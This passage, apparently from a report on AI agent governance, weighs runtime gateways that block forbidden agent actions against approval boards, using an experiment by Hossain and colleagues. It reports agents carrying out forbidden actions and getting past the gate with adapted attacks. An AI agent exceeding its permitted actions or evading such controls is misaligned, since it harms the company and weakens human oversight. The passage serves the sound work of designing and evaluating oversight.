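A single gateway can stop the whole company if it fails. Kaptein and colleagues say that a company with a legal duty to control its agents should block all of them whenever the gateway is down. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. That may be acceptable for an agent that pays suppliers but not for one that handles emergency calls. A company could let harmless agents continue during a failure and keep a second gateway ready for the others.

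A backup gateway doesn't protect against a bad rule, because both gateways would apply it. If an administrator types $50,000 instead of $500, every agent covered by that rule gets the higher limit, whereas a board that misjudges one application affects only one agent. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that a new policy at first only record what it would have blocked, so that people can check the results before it takes effect. The company should also apply the separation of duties to the rules by having a second person approve any change.

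### Can a gateway replace the board?

Runtime controls reduce the damage from a bad approval, which can make it safer to let teams approve their own agents. In the earlier comparison, which assumed no bypassing, a strict board did better than team review when L, the harm from a bad agent relative to the benefit of a good one, was above 3.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the gate cut the first agent's forbidden actions from 52 to 6. If a gateway prevented the same share of harm, an L of 20 would drop to about 2.3, or 2.4 after allowing for the legitimate work that the gate blocked, and approval by the teams would be slightly better. For an agent that edits bank details and has an L of 200, the same gateway would reduce L to about 24, and the board would still be better.

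The result for the first case is fragile. When Hossain and colleagues used attacks adapted to their gate, the agent carried out 12 forbidden actions instead of 6. An L of 20 would then fall only to between 4 and 5, and the board would be ahead again. The calculation also assumes that the gateway prevents severe and minor harm equally well, which nobody has established. No one appears to have compared incidents at companies that rely on gateways with those at companies that rely on boards.

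A gateway, like the templates BCG recommends, can take over much of a board's routine checking but not its judgment. Whoever wrote the $500 rule decided, for every agent it covers, that small payments don't need a person's review. The board could therefore spend more time on the rules and on agents whose important actions don't pass through the gateway, while teams approve agents that the gateway can reliably limit.
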